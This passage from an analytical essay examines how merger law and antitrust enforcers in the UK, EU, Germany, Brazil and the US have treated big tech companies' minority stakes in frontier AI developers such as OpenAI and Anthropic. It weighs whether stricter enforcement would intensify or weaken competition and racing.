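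The CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not set its policy, since OpenAI had sought investors, computing power and customers in ways that did not suit Microsoft. Because control had not changed, the CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

Microsoft loosened the computing terms only six weeks before the CMA's decision, and the CMA gave the looser terms particular weight because it was judging the partnership as it then stood. A company under review can therefore improve its chances by loosening its ties before the authority decides. There is no public evidence that Microsoft did so for this reason, and OpenAI's need for more computers than Microsoft could supply is enough to explain the change. Either way, by the end of the inquiry OpenAI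 had more sources of money and more computers for training, so it had less reason to slow down for lack of either.

The CMA's main concern was foreclosure, which means denying or worsening rivals' access to an input or to customers. For example, Microsoft might have kept OpenAI's models from competing cloud providers and makers of office software. The CMA was not worried about speed. It listed helping developers "bring their models to market faster" among the benefits of such partnerships, though someone worried about racing would count that as a drawback.

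TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports some critics' argument that government pressure on regulators to support growth may have influenced the result. In January 2025 ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The government did put pressure on regulators, but the German authority had reached much the same conclusion more than a year earlier, under a different government and a law that covers smaller stakes.

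### The other merger reviews

| Deal | Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Germany, 2023 | No jurisdiction | Influence came before OpenAI had much German business |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | No jurisdiction | No lasting control |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK, 2025 | No jurisdiction | Influence since 2019, but no rise to control |
| Microsoft–Mistral | UK, 2024 | No jurisdiction | Stake under 1%, no dependence on Microsoft |
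| Microsoft–Mistral | Brazil, 2026 | No duty to notify | Stake under 5%, no control |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK, 2024 | No jurisdiction | UK sales and market share too small |
| Google–Anthropic | UK, 2024 | No jurisdiction | No material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | UK, 2024 | Cleared after review | Harm to competition unlikely |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Germany, 2024 | No jurisdiction | Too little German business |
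| Microsoft–Inflection | Brazil, 2026 | Cleared after review | Harm to competition unlikely |

Germany's Bundeskartellamt closed its case on OpenAI in November 2023, just before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, it said that Microsoft had gained competitively significant influence by 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. That met the first part of the German test, but a company must notify such a deal only if the target also has substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. In the authority's view, Microsoft's new investment that year did not deepen the existing link between the companies.

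The British and German authorities ran into the same timing problem. When Microsoft gained its influence, OpenAI was too small for merger law to cover the deal or for officials to take an interest. By the time OpenAI mattered, the influence was old and nothing new had happened that they could review. The problem is likely to recur in any industry where a research company can become a market leader within five years. American law avoids it because the government can challenge an old stake for its present effects, as it did in *du Pont*.

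The European Commission needed evidence of control, which is harder to show than influence. Fortune (2024) reported in May that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because Microsoft's deal with OpenAI fell short of a takeover. The next month, the Commission announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, according to Groza's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside British merger review because of Anthropic's size. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Anthropic's annual UK sales were no more than £70 million, then the legal minimum, and that the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any product or service in the UK. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but it said that Amazon's right to consult with and advise Anthropic's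 managers on significant business issues could, in principle, contribute to such a finding. Anthropic would almost certainly exceed the sales threshold today, so a further investment by Amazon could require the CMA to decide whether Amazon has material influence.

The CMA did reach the question of influence in Google's case. Google held non-voting shares, notes that could convert only into more non-voting shares, and consultation rights much like Amazon's. It had no seat on Anthropic's board. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found no material influence, partly because other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company, and its main cloud provider was Amazon. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly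 about technical matters, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

Amazon's presence therefore helped to clear Google. This makes sense as a judgment about influence, since two investors who disagree may each have less say than one would alone. The reasoning does not hold for the profit channel, because if Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, two of its competitors instead of one have a reason to compete a little less hard against it.

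The French developer Mistral was the simplest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that could convert into less than 1% of the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) is useful mainly for explaining when a supply contract could amount to material influence. It could do so if it made the developer dependent on the supplier, for example by requiring it to use one cloud exclusively or by restricting how it sold its technology. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had for years been testing how far material influence extends to minority shareholdings, and that the AI cases let it examine contracts as well.

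In Britain, a board seat has helped bring a minority stake under merger review. Amazon agreed in 2019 to buy 16% of the food-delivery company Deliveroo, and the CMA found that it could review the purchase. The reasons included Amazon's seat on the board and its supply of cloud computing, according to MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is nearly the same size and comes with a far larger cloud contract, but it gives Amazon neither votes nor a board seat.

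Authorities treated only one deal in the table as a merger, and that deal did not depend on a minority stake. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the developer Inflection, including two of its founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* treats this as a merger and clears it. The Bundeskartellamt called it a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), but Inflection's chatbot had too few German users for the authority to review the deal. The European Commission took no decision.

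On 13 May 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Microsoft and Inflection to notify their deal within 30 days, although their Brazilian sales were below the usual minimum for notification. CADE used a discretionary power to call in smaller deals, reasoning that a young AI company's main assets are often its staff and technology. It cleared the deal without conditions in July (Baumert, *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*, 2026). CADE dismissed its case on Microsoft and Mistral but opened investigations into Google's deals with the AI companies Windsurf and Hume AI.

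Inflection had been training its own general models, but it stopped trying to compete at the frontier after Microsoft hired its team. Merger law could apply to this deal, which removed a developer, but the authorities that examined its effects allowed it. Their decisions give little reason to think they would have blocked a minority stake if they had been able to review one.

### Why the FTC's study led to no case

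Section 7 of the Clayton Act gave the American agencies the legal power that the European ones lacked, but the FTC began with a study. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to hand over information even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The staff wrote that an analysis of the partnerships' effect on competition was "beyond the scope of this report". A case under section 7 would have required that analysis, along with a definition of the market and evidence of likely harm.

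The FTC published the staff report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The report's fifth section listed possible harms, such as cloud companies limiting other developers' access to computing power or learning sensitive information about their partners. The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from that section. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

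Ferguson objected to the evidence and did not defend the partnerships. He warned that rushing to regulate AI might strangle the technology or drive it abroad. But he also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". His concern was that developers would compete too little, and neither he nor his colleague raised the possibility that they might compete too hard and neglect safety.

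Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's concerns about the fifth section, but thought the report left "no doubt" about how much Google, Amazon and Microsoft shape AI markets. She suggested that the FTC might next examine whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms that restrict free speech. That study would focus on what AI products let people say and would have little to do with ownership.

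Ferguson became chairman three days after writing his statement. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs read the two statements as a strong sign that the new administration would look more closely at large technology companies' role in AI. For minority stakes, that has not happened so far. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The government came closest to forcing the sale of a stake during its search monopoly case against Google, when the Department of Justice asked for the sale of Google's Anthropic shares but later withdrew the request.

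In late 2024 the FTC opened a broader antitrust inquiry into Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the agency was sending demands for information to Microsoft's competitors. The FTC has not announced a lawsuit or a decision to close the inquiry. In October 2026 American technology managers were still calling for regulators to act on Microsoft's licensing practices (Woollacott, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*, 2026). They complained that fees push them towards Microsoft's cloud, and that complaint would remain even if Microsoft sold its entire stake in OpenAI.

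In its latest demands to the developers themselves, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for records on AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law, so it can investigate careless releases without making a claim about ownership.

European authorities are also examining how large companies behave, regardless of what they own. The CMA is investigating whether Microsoft has strategic market status, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. Computer Weekly's *The £1,100 lock-in* (2026) describes the responses the CMA received. In December 2026, Hale reported in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* that the EU might treat Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers, large platforms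 that must follow special rules under its Digital Markets Act. Such rules could make it easier for a developer to switch clouds, but they would not change the companies' shareholdings.

### The observer seat and Musk's lawsuit

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 contracts with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's board, which it never used. The 2023 contracts did not include that right. Microsoft gained an observer seat in December 2023 but gave it up in July 2024, telling OpenAI that it was confident in the new board's progress and no longer needed the seat. The press had expected Apple to take a similar seat, but it did not.

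Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but the timing also helped its legal position. The CMA later cited the loss of the seat as one sign that Microsoft's influence was limited. Losing the seat probably made little difference to Microsoft, because the two companies still met regularly and the licence still required OpenAI to disclose certain information about its technology.

In November 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, added Microsoft and several antitrust claims to his existing lawsuit against OpenAI. One claim was that Microsoft and OpenAI had broken section 8's ban on interlocks. Musk pointed to Reid Hoffman, who had been a director of both companies, and to Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had been its observer on OpenAI's board.

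Musk also alleged that OpenAI had asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to fund its rivals, including xAI and Anthropic, and that this amounted to an unlawful boycott. Altman later testified that there had been no general ban, but that OpenAI had warned investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose this access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor.

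The two versions affect racing differently. A general ban would have made it harder for rival developers to raise money, and might have left fewer of them at the frontier. The narrower condition would mainly have stopped an investor from passing one competitor's secrets to another, which is also the purpose of interlock law. Neither kept the largest investors to one developer for long, since Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

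On 10 January 2025 the FTC and the Department of Justice filed a statement in the case. They took no position on the facts, but argued that ending an interlock does not automatically defeat a claim over it, and that a company should not be able to avoid section 8 by sending an observer instead of a director. The second argument goes beyond the text of the statute, which mentions only directors and officers. If courts accepted it, companies would have to treat observer seats at competitors much like directorships.

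The courts have not so far accepted the argument that section 8 covers board observers. In March 2025 the judge refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which required him to show that he was likely to win. The trial in spring 2026 was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It did not include the antitrust claims, which do not appear to have led to a final ruling on observers. Companies therefore know that the agencies once disapproved of observer seats at competitors, but not whether a judge would forbid them.

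### Do companies write these deals to avoid the tests?

The terms of the largest stakes closely match the gaps in the law. Non-voting shares and unconverted notes need no advance filing in the United States, and they carry no votes for an authority in London or Brussels to count. An investor without a director or officer on the developer's board has no interlock under the text of section 8. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the public offering, and contractual limits help to keep their shareholdings below the 25% at which the CMA usually finds material influence. A developer with several cloud suppliers is also harder to describe as dependent on one of them.

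Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, argues that this is deliberate. She counts eight transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023, and the authorities found nearly all of them to be outside merger law. She adds that advisory firms increasingly describe the structure of a deal as a main tool for managing merger risk. She thinks a legal test may do little to restrain companies that know exactly where its boundary lies and design their deals to fall outside it.

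The pattern is clear, but competition law may not be the reason for it. Anthropic's founders wanted to keep control of their company, so they had good reason to refuse votes to Google and Amazon even without competition law. Having several suppliers also lets developers bargain for better prices and get more computers. Microsoft lost its right to appoint a director in January 2023, almost a year before the CMA opened its inquiry. Competition law most likely influenced the changes made while authorities were watching, which were to the observer seat and perhaps the computing terms, but even these have ordinary commercial explanations.

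Whatever the motive, these terms reduce an investor's influence much more than its profit interest. Suppose Google could cut the price of its own models and raise its profit by $50 million while lowering Anthropic's by $400 million. Google's 13.4% share of Anthropic's loss would be $53.6 million, so the price cut would not be worth making, whether or not Google's shares carried votes. Few price cuts would be so lopsided, but the example shows that taking away an investor's votes does not change its share of the other company's losses.

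None of the published reviews measured this effect, because the British, German and EU tests all begin with influence or control. Only section 7 clearly reaches a silent financial interest, and even there, an investor that gives up votes and board seats can more easily argue that it holds its shares solely for investment. Groza thinks the biggest concerns about these partnerships are systemic and that merger control should not be the main tool for addressing them. The profit channel supports her point, since several small interests can matter together even if none would justify a case alone.

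The law has not removed influence altogether. The CMA found that Microsoft still had a high degree of influence over OpenAI after giving up its board rights and loosening its hold on OpenAI's computing supply, because the licence and the remaining contracts were still in place. Microsoft later gave up its right of first refusal too, in the October 2025 restructuring. Vaithyanathan describes this as dependence that became a disclosed shareholding and a new set of contractual rights, without ever reaching the threshold for control.

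That restructuring also changed Microsoft's profit interest. When the CMA reviewed the partnership, Microsoft's returns were capped, at about $92 billion according to FTC staff, and anything above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Below the cap, Microsoft was reportedly entitled to as much as 49% of the profits, and possibly more. It now owns ordinary shares, which give it a smaller share of the profits but no cap. Microsoft therefore has less reason than before to avoid taking business from OpenAI if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but more reason if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in the world, because the old cap would eventually have stopped Microsoft's gains.

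## The case that stricter enforcement would make developers compete harder

Some competition specialists think American enforcers should already have acted against these stakes. Sharma, an economist who runs the advocacy group NextGen Competition, wants them to make the companies unwind their holdings. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that this would restore incentives to compete that the holdings have weakened. OpenAI and Anthropic might displace the big cloud companies, but shares and spending commitments tie them to those companies. In Sharma's view, these arrangements "simply create the appearance of competition while allowing consolidation".

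Sharma thinks Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is exactly what Guideline 11 was written for. In emails that came out during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He favoured investing anyway, because his "worst case scenario" was that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's and share its next big innovation with Microsoft's competitors. Sharma concludes from these emails that Microsoft invested largely to protect its cloud business. The emails support that reading, but they also show Microsoft competing hard with Amazon for a customer. Scott also warned in 2019 that Microsoft was years behind in machine learning, which suggests a less defensive motive.

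Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, worries more about supply. In June 2026, she described two conflicts of interest. Nvidia owns parts of some developers and sells chips to their competitors, and SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic while developing Grok. Jing discloses that she owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft and has worked for a company that sells AI chips.

### When it pays to refuse a sale

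Suppose Nvidia refuses to sell $10 billion worth of chips to a developer it owns no shares in. The chips would have cost $3 billion to make, so Nvidia loses a margin of $7 billion. Without the chips, the developer cannot serve all its customers, and enough of them switch to OpenAI to raise OpenAI's profit by $8 billion. Nvidia owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, so its share of that increase is $280 million, far less than the $7 billion it lost.

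This kind of foreclosure pays only if

s × D > M

where M is the margin the supplier loses on the refused sales, D is the extra profit of the developer it partly owns, and s is its share of that developer. With a 3.5% share, OpenAI's profit would have to rise by $200 billion for Nvidia to break even. Nvidia had earlier signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). At the valuation of OpenAI's last funding round, that would have bought nearly 12%, and OpenAI's profit would still have had to rise by about $60 billion.

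Scarcity changes the answer, because a supplier with a queue of buyers can sell the refused chips to someone else. If it resells a fraction r of them at the same price, the condition becomes

s × D > (1 − r) × M

When every chip has another buyer, r is 1 and refusing a customer costs the seller nothing, so even a tiny stake could decide which of two customers gets the chips. Scarcity also makes D larger, since the refused developer cannot easily buy elsewhere.

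The table applies the example's figures, a lost margin of $7 billion and an extra profit of $8 billion, to the actual stakes. The third column shows the extra profit the developer would need for the supplier to break even if the supplier could resell none of the refused chips or computing. The fourth shows the share the supplier would have to resell to break even if the developer's extra profit were $8 billion.

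| Supplier and developer | Supplier's interest | Extra profit needed with no resale | Share it must resell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Anthropic | 0.91% | $769 billion | 99% |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | About 3.5% | $200 billion | 96% |
| Google, Anthropic | 13.4% | $52 billion | 85% |
| Amazon, Anthropic | 23.6%, counting all its notes | $30 billion | 73% |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | 23–27% | $26–30 billion | 69–74% |

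On these figures, Jing's argument fits the cloud companies better than Nvidia. But the cloud companies also sell their own models, which would gain some of the customers of a developer they refused to supply. That would still give them a reason to refuse after they sold their shares.

The formula also leaves out what happens later. A developer that lost its supply of Nvidia chips would have good reason to switch to Google's or Amazon's, and Nvidia benefits from having many customers. Jing goes too far when she writes that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would make favouritism "not just incentivized but required". That duty could not require Nvidia to refuse a customer when doing so would lose money, and American courts give boards wide discretion over whom to supply.

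Jing reports no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the developers it partly owns, but the chip shortage is well documented. FTC staff quote a cloud company that wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups needing short bursts of computing. According to another internal document, a few large customers were using a disproportionate amount of scarce chips while getting steep discounts. Small developers did go short, but a cloud company would prefer large customers with long contracts whether or not it owned part of them.

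The evidence points away from foreclosure among the largest developers. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's biggest corporate shareholders, yet both supply computing to its rival OpenAI. Smaller developers can find computing too. Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for it through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). This deal is imperfect evidence, however, because Nvidia, which makes the chips, had invested in Reflection.

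Nvidia may also help a developer without giving it priority for chips. *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (SiliconANGLE, July 2026) describes a possible loan guarantee. If Nvidia guaranteed the whole loan, it could lose far more from OpenAI's failure than the $30 billion it paid for its shares. If OpenAI were close to default, an extra dollar of its profit might save Nvidia as much as a dollar, while Nvidia would gain only 3.5 cents as a shareholder. Nvidia would then have a much stronger incentive to foreclose OpenAI's rivals than the table suggests, and an order to sell the shares would leave the guarantee in place.

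Scarcity also makes a refusal to supply harder to punish. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation, sometimes makes it illegal for a monopolist to stop dealing with a competitor. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a joint ticket with a smaller resort, giving up short-term profit to weaken that rival. In *Trinko* (2004) the Court read that precedent narrowly. Jing explains that a plaintiff must now show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no sensible reason except to harm competitors. A supplier with a queue of buyers gives up almost nothing by turning one away, so the refusals most likely to be profitable are among the hardest to challenge under section 2. This is perhaps the best argument for challenging the stake itself earlier, because section 7 of the Clayton Act requires only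 a likely loss of competition.

### The case against Stargate

Jing's concern about suppliers is part of a wider one. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi warn that companies that dominate one layer of the AI industry, such as chips or cloud computing, may extend their power into others. Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale Law School, applies a similar argument to Stargate, the data-centre venture between OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm are its technology partners.

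*AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build 'Stargate'* (Tully, 2025) sets out Singh's antitrust case against the project. Singh accepts that models and applications are competitive, but sees little competition in the layers below them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 70% of the cloud market, and Nvidia has at least 80% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most developers train on. Her first claim, under the Clayton Act, is that Stargate will probably weaken competition in these lower layers. Oracle used to put pressure on the larger cloud companies with lower prices and flat fees, and Singh fears that it will now price like Microsoft. She also thinks that Microsoft might stop designing chips to compete with Nvidia's and Arm's. Her second claim is that Stargate breaks the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade, because it replaces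 several independent decision-makers with one.

The second claim depends on how closely the partners work together, and Stargate has published little about its ownership or management. Different groups of partners are developing different sites. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Such a lease does not require Oracle and Microsoft to agree on anything. If Stargate is mostly a collection of such deals, it looks more like ordinary supply than a merger of competitors.

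### What suppliers learn, and how hard it is to leave them

Jing writes that a company renting out computers necessarily learns its customer's training schedule, research priorities and model design choices. That is probably too strong. The company can see how heavily a customer uses the machines, but in the partnerships the FTC studied, the cloud companies learned about model design through contractual rights, meetings and shared staff.

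Cloud companies can collect some information without owning shares, including through their marketplaces, which offer many developers' models. Microsoft's marketplace had nearly 1,700 models in May 2024. At least one cloud company tracked how often customers chose its own models over other developers' and used the results in business decisions. It could do this to any developer on its marketplace. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting AI's future computing needs. FTC staff documented this access but left open how much of an advantage it gave.

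Switching suppliers can be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips often has to be rewritten for another's, and cloud companies may charge for moving data out. Jing adds that smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave cannot compete for these customers if they also have to offer billions of dollars in investment. She says OpenAI threatened antitrust action over the spending requirements in its cloud contract.

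This is less of a worry now that OpenAI and Anthropic have added suppliers, but each new contract adds a large bill that the developer must earn enough to pay.

### SpaceX's computers and Anthropic

SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, but it may have as much power over Anthropic as some shareholders do. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in early 2026 and instead grew at an eightyfold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It ran short of computing power, and in May it rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX kept a second site, Colossus 2, for Grok. It also had a practical reason to rent out Colossus 1, which it had struggled to connect to its other data centres (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026).

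The deal has grown since then. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms running into 2029. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December 2026. Either company can give 90 days' notice under one agreement from January 2027 and under the other from March.

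Jing fears that SpaceX could use this position to pressure Anthropic, for example by raising prices or worsening service at a critical moment. Her fear has some basis, because Anthropic would struggle to replace that much computing within the 90-day notice period. But SpaceX would also have a lot to lose, since one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Jing also worries that SpaceX could pass what it learns about Anthropic to the Grok team, though she cites no instance of this.

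Her other fear is that SpaceX will compete less hard because it profits from Anthropic's success. How strong that incentive is depends on how much SpaceX would lose if Anthropic left. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. SpaceX was arguing that it did not have to file the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that SpaceX was already discussing a large computing deal with the Pentagon. If SpaceX could quickly find another tenant, it would lose little by taking Anthropic's customers.

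Jing's two fears about SpaceX are therefore strongest under opposite conditions. In a shortage, SpaceX has more power over Anthropic because Anthropic cannot easily replace it, and little reason to go easy on Anthropic because it can easily find another tenant. In a glut, SpaceX would need Anthropic's rent, so it would have less power over Anthropic and more reason to go easy on it.

A shortage could still weaken Grok in a simpler way, because SpaceX cannot rent out the chips it uses for its own models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk warned in November 2026 that renting out computing might be more profitable than developing new AI, and that he was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. This is the best evidence for Jing's prediction that SpaceX would compete less, but SpaceX would have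 the same incentive if the Pentagon were paying the rent. SpaceX has also not given up on Grok. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that it planned to train the model on all the company's information, including its employees' work.

### Can competition be fierce and still be weakened?

Jing argues that visible activity can hide weaker incentives to compete. She is answering the objection that these companies already compete hard. She quotes the economist Jason Furman, who called the market for language models "fiercely competitive", and agrees that it moves fast. But outsiders who see each new Gemini model, for example, would never hear about a price cut that Google decided against to avoid hurting Anthropic.

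The reply is sound, since a small stake stops only marginal projects, but one could give the same reply even if the stakes had no effect. One test would be whether Google competes less aggressively for Anthropic's customers than for OpenAI's, since it has no known stake in OpenAI. Neither Sharma nor Jing makes this comparison.

Singh replies that the harm comes later. She told Tully that technology markets usually look competitive at first, but that companies then learn to stay out of each other's markets and share the profits. Recently, though, companies have mostly moved into each other's markets. OpenAI has gone into data centres, and SpaceX, which also rents out computers, has bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

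If this view is right, stricter enforcement would increase competitive pressure. Google and Amazon would push their own models harder against Anthropic's, and Anthropic would then lose more by being slow. Sharma expects "greater innovation and a wider choice" of suppliers, and counts this as a gain. Someone worried about racing could accept this argument and oppose stricter enforcement because it would increase competition.

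The camp also expects more independent developers, because newcomers could get chips and computing on fairer terms. But Sharma also sees AI investment as a bubble and wants to deflate it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's reported earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and gains like that encourage further investment. If enforcement ended those gains, developers might have less money for training, which would slow them down and could put some out of business. Sharma's proposal could therefore increase the incentive to race while reducing the money available for it.

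Stricter enforcement would probably make safety coordination harder. Ending overlapping boards, as Sharma wants, would remove one way for competitors to share warnings as well as business secrets. Singh also warns that Project Glasswing could break antitrust law, and she wants regulators to make sure it does not become a front for a cartel. In this consortium, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in critical software. Glasswing does not involve anyone slowing down, so an enforcer who shared her suspicion of it would probably look even harder at an agreement between developers to delay their releases.

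## The case that stricter enforcement would leave fewer developers

Opponents of stricter enforcement think Microsoft, Amazon and Google have been paying for rivals that would not otherwise exist. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues this at length in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Barnett writes that without Microsoft's money and computers, OpenAI "might still be a relatively unknown startup".

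Barnett argues that a leading model takes billions of dollars to build and may lose money for years. Venture capitalists may refuse to risk that much on one company, and a company with no revenue can hardly sell shares to the public. Cloud companies already have the money and the data centres. If authorities blocked their deals with developers, Barnett expects that some developers would never start, others would grow more slowly, and much of the work would move inside the few companies rich enough to pay for it themselves.

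Barnett also thinks critics have to show that OpenAI could have entered at a comparable pace with some other kind of funding. Otherwise they are comparing a real market with an ideal one, a mistake the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. The demand is fair, but Barnett has not shown that OpenAI couldn't have done so. He says only that a partnership with a large technology company "may have been a predicate condition" for OpenAI's entry.

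Between July 2019 and December 2025, by Barnett's count, Microsoft joined large funding rounds for 18 AI companies, including the model developers OpenAI, Inflection, Adept and G42. An investor that doesn't know which developer will win has a reason to keep several in business. But Inflection stopped competing at the frontier within a year of Microsoft's investment, when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Barnett suggests that the cost of training explains the hiring deal too, in which case Microsoft's money did not sustain Inflection for long.

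The White House has taken a similar position on enforcement. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of its National Economic Council, said in March 2026 that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that one overtook another every week.

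The five developers Baasch counted were presumably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta fund their models from other profits, and xAI had Elon Musk to attract investors. Only OpenAI and Anthropic might not have got this far without a cloud company's money. If Barnett is right, a strict rule in 2019 could have left three developers instead of five. The count alone doesn't show whether he is right, because if he is wrong, there would have been five even under that rule.

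### The attempt to make Google sell its Anthropic stake

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Department of Justice and a group of states asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies whose products might compete with search, and to bar it from buying more. They feared that Google would use AI to protect its position in search, but they had not accused it of breaking the law by investing in Anthropic.

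Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). It said that Google held only non-voting shares, and that ending the relationship would harm both Anthropic and competition. Godoy reported for Reuters that Anthropic also argued that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. This was a good objection to an order that would bind Google but not Microsoft, but it has much less force against a general rule on minority stakes, which would apply to both.

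On 7 March 2025 the government dropped the forced sale. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) attributes the change to evidence gathered before the hearing, which indicated that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The Department did not describe the evidence or specify the consequences. It was still concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for 30 days' notice of future investments instead.

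Politics may have played a part, since a new administration had taken office in January. But the same filing still demanded that Google sell its Chrome browser, so the Department had not become lenient toward Google in general. Something in the evidence probably did make it worry about AI funding.

Anthropic also objected to the notice requirement, saying it would be a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, according to techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*. This seems exaggerated, because companies routinely give similar notice of large voting-share purchases and still make them. The US Department of Justice (2025) explained after the hearing that the requirement would have covered deals that the ordinary filing rules miss, including purchases of non-voting shares like Google's in Anthropic.

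The US Department of Justice (2025) answered Anthropic in its proposed findings by quoting testimony from Google's own economic expert that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI". If he was right, the sale the department had abandoned two months earlier would have been less dangerous than it had feared.

Mehta agreed about funding, finding in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September, that AI developers "have access to a lot of capital". But one of his two examples was Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which is little evidence of how developers would manage without strategic investors. He rejected the notice requirement because Google's illegal conduct had not involved buying stakes in other companies. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December,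 restricts Google's distribution deals and makes it share search data with competitors. Google kept its Anthropic shares and remained free to buy more.

No judge decided whether Anthropic needed Google's money, but Anthropic's fundraising while the proposal was pending offers some evidence. On 3 March 2025, four days before the government withdrew the proposal, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. The threat of a forced sale did not deter these investors, although they may have thought one unlikely.

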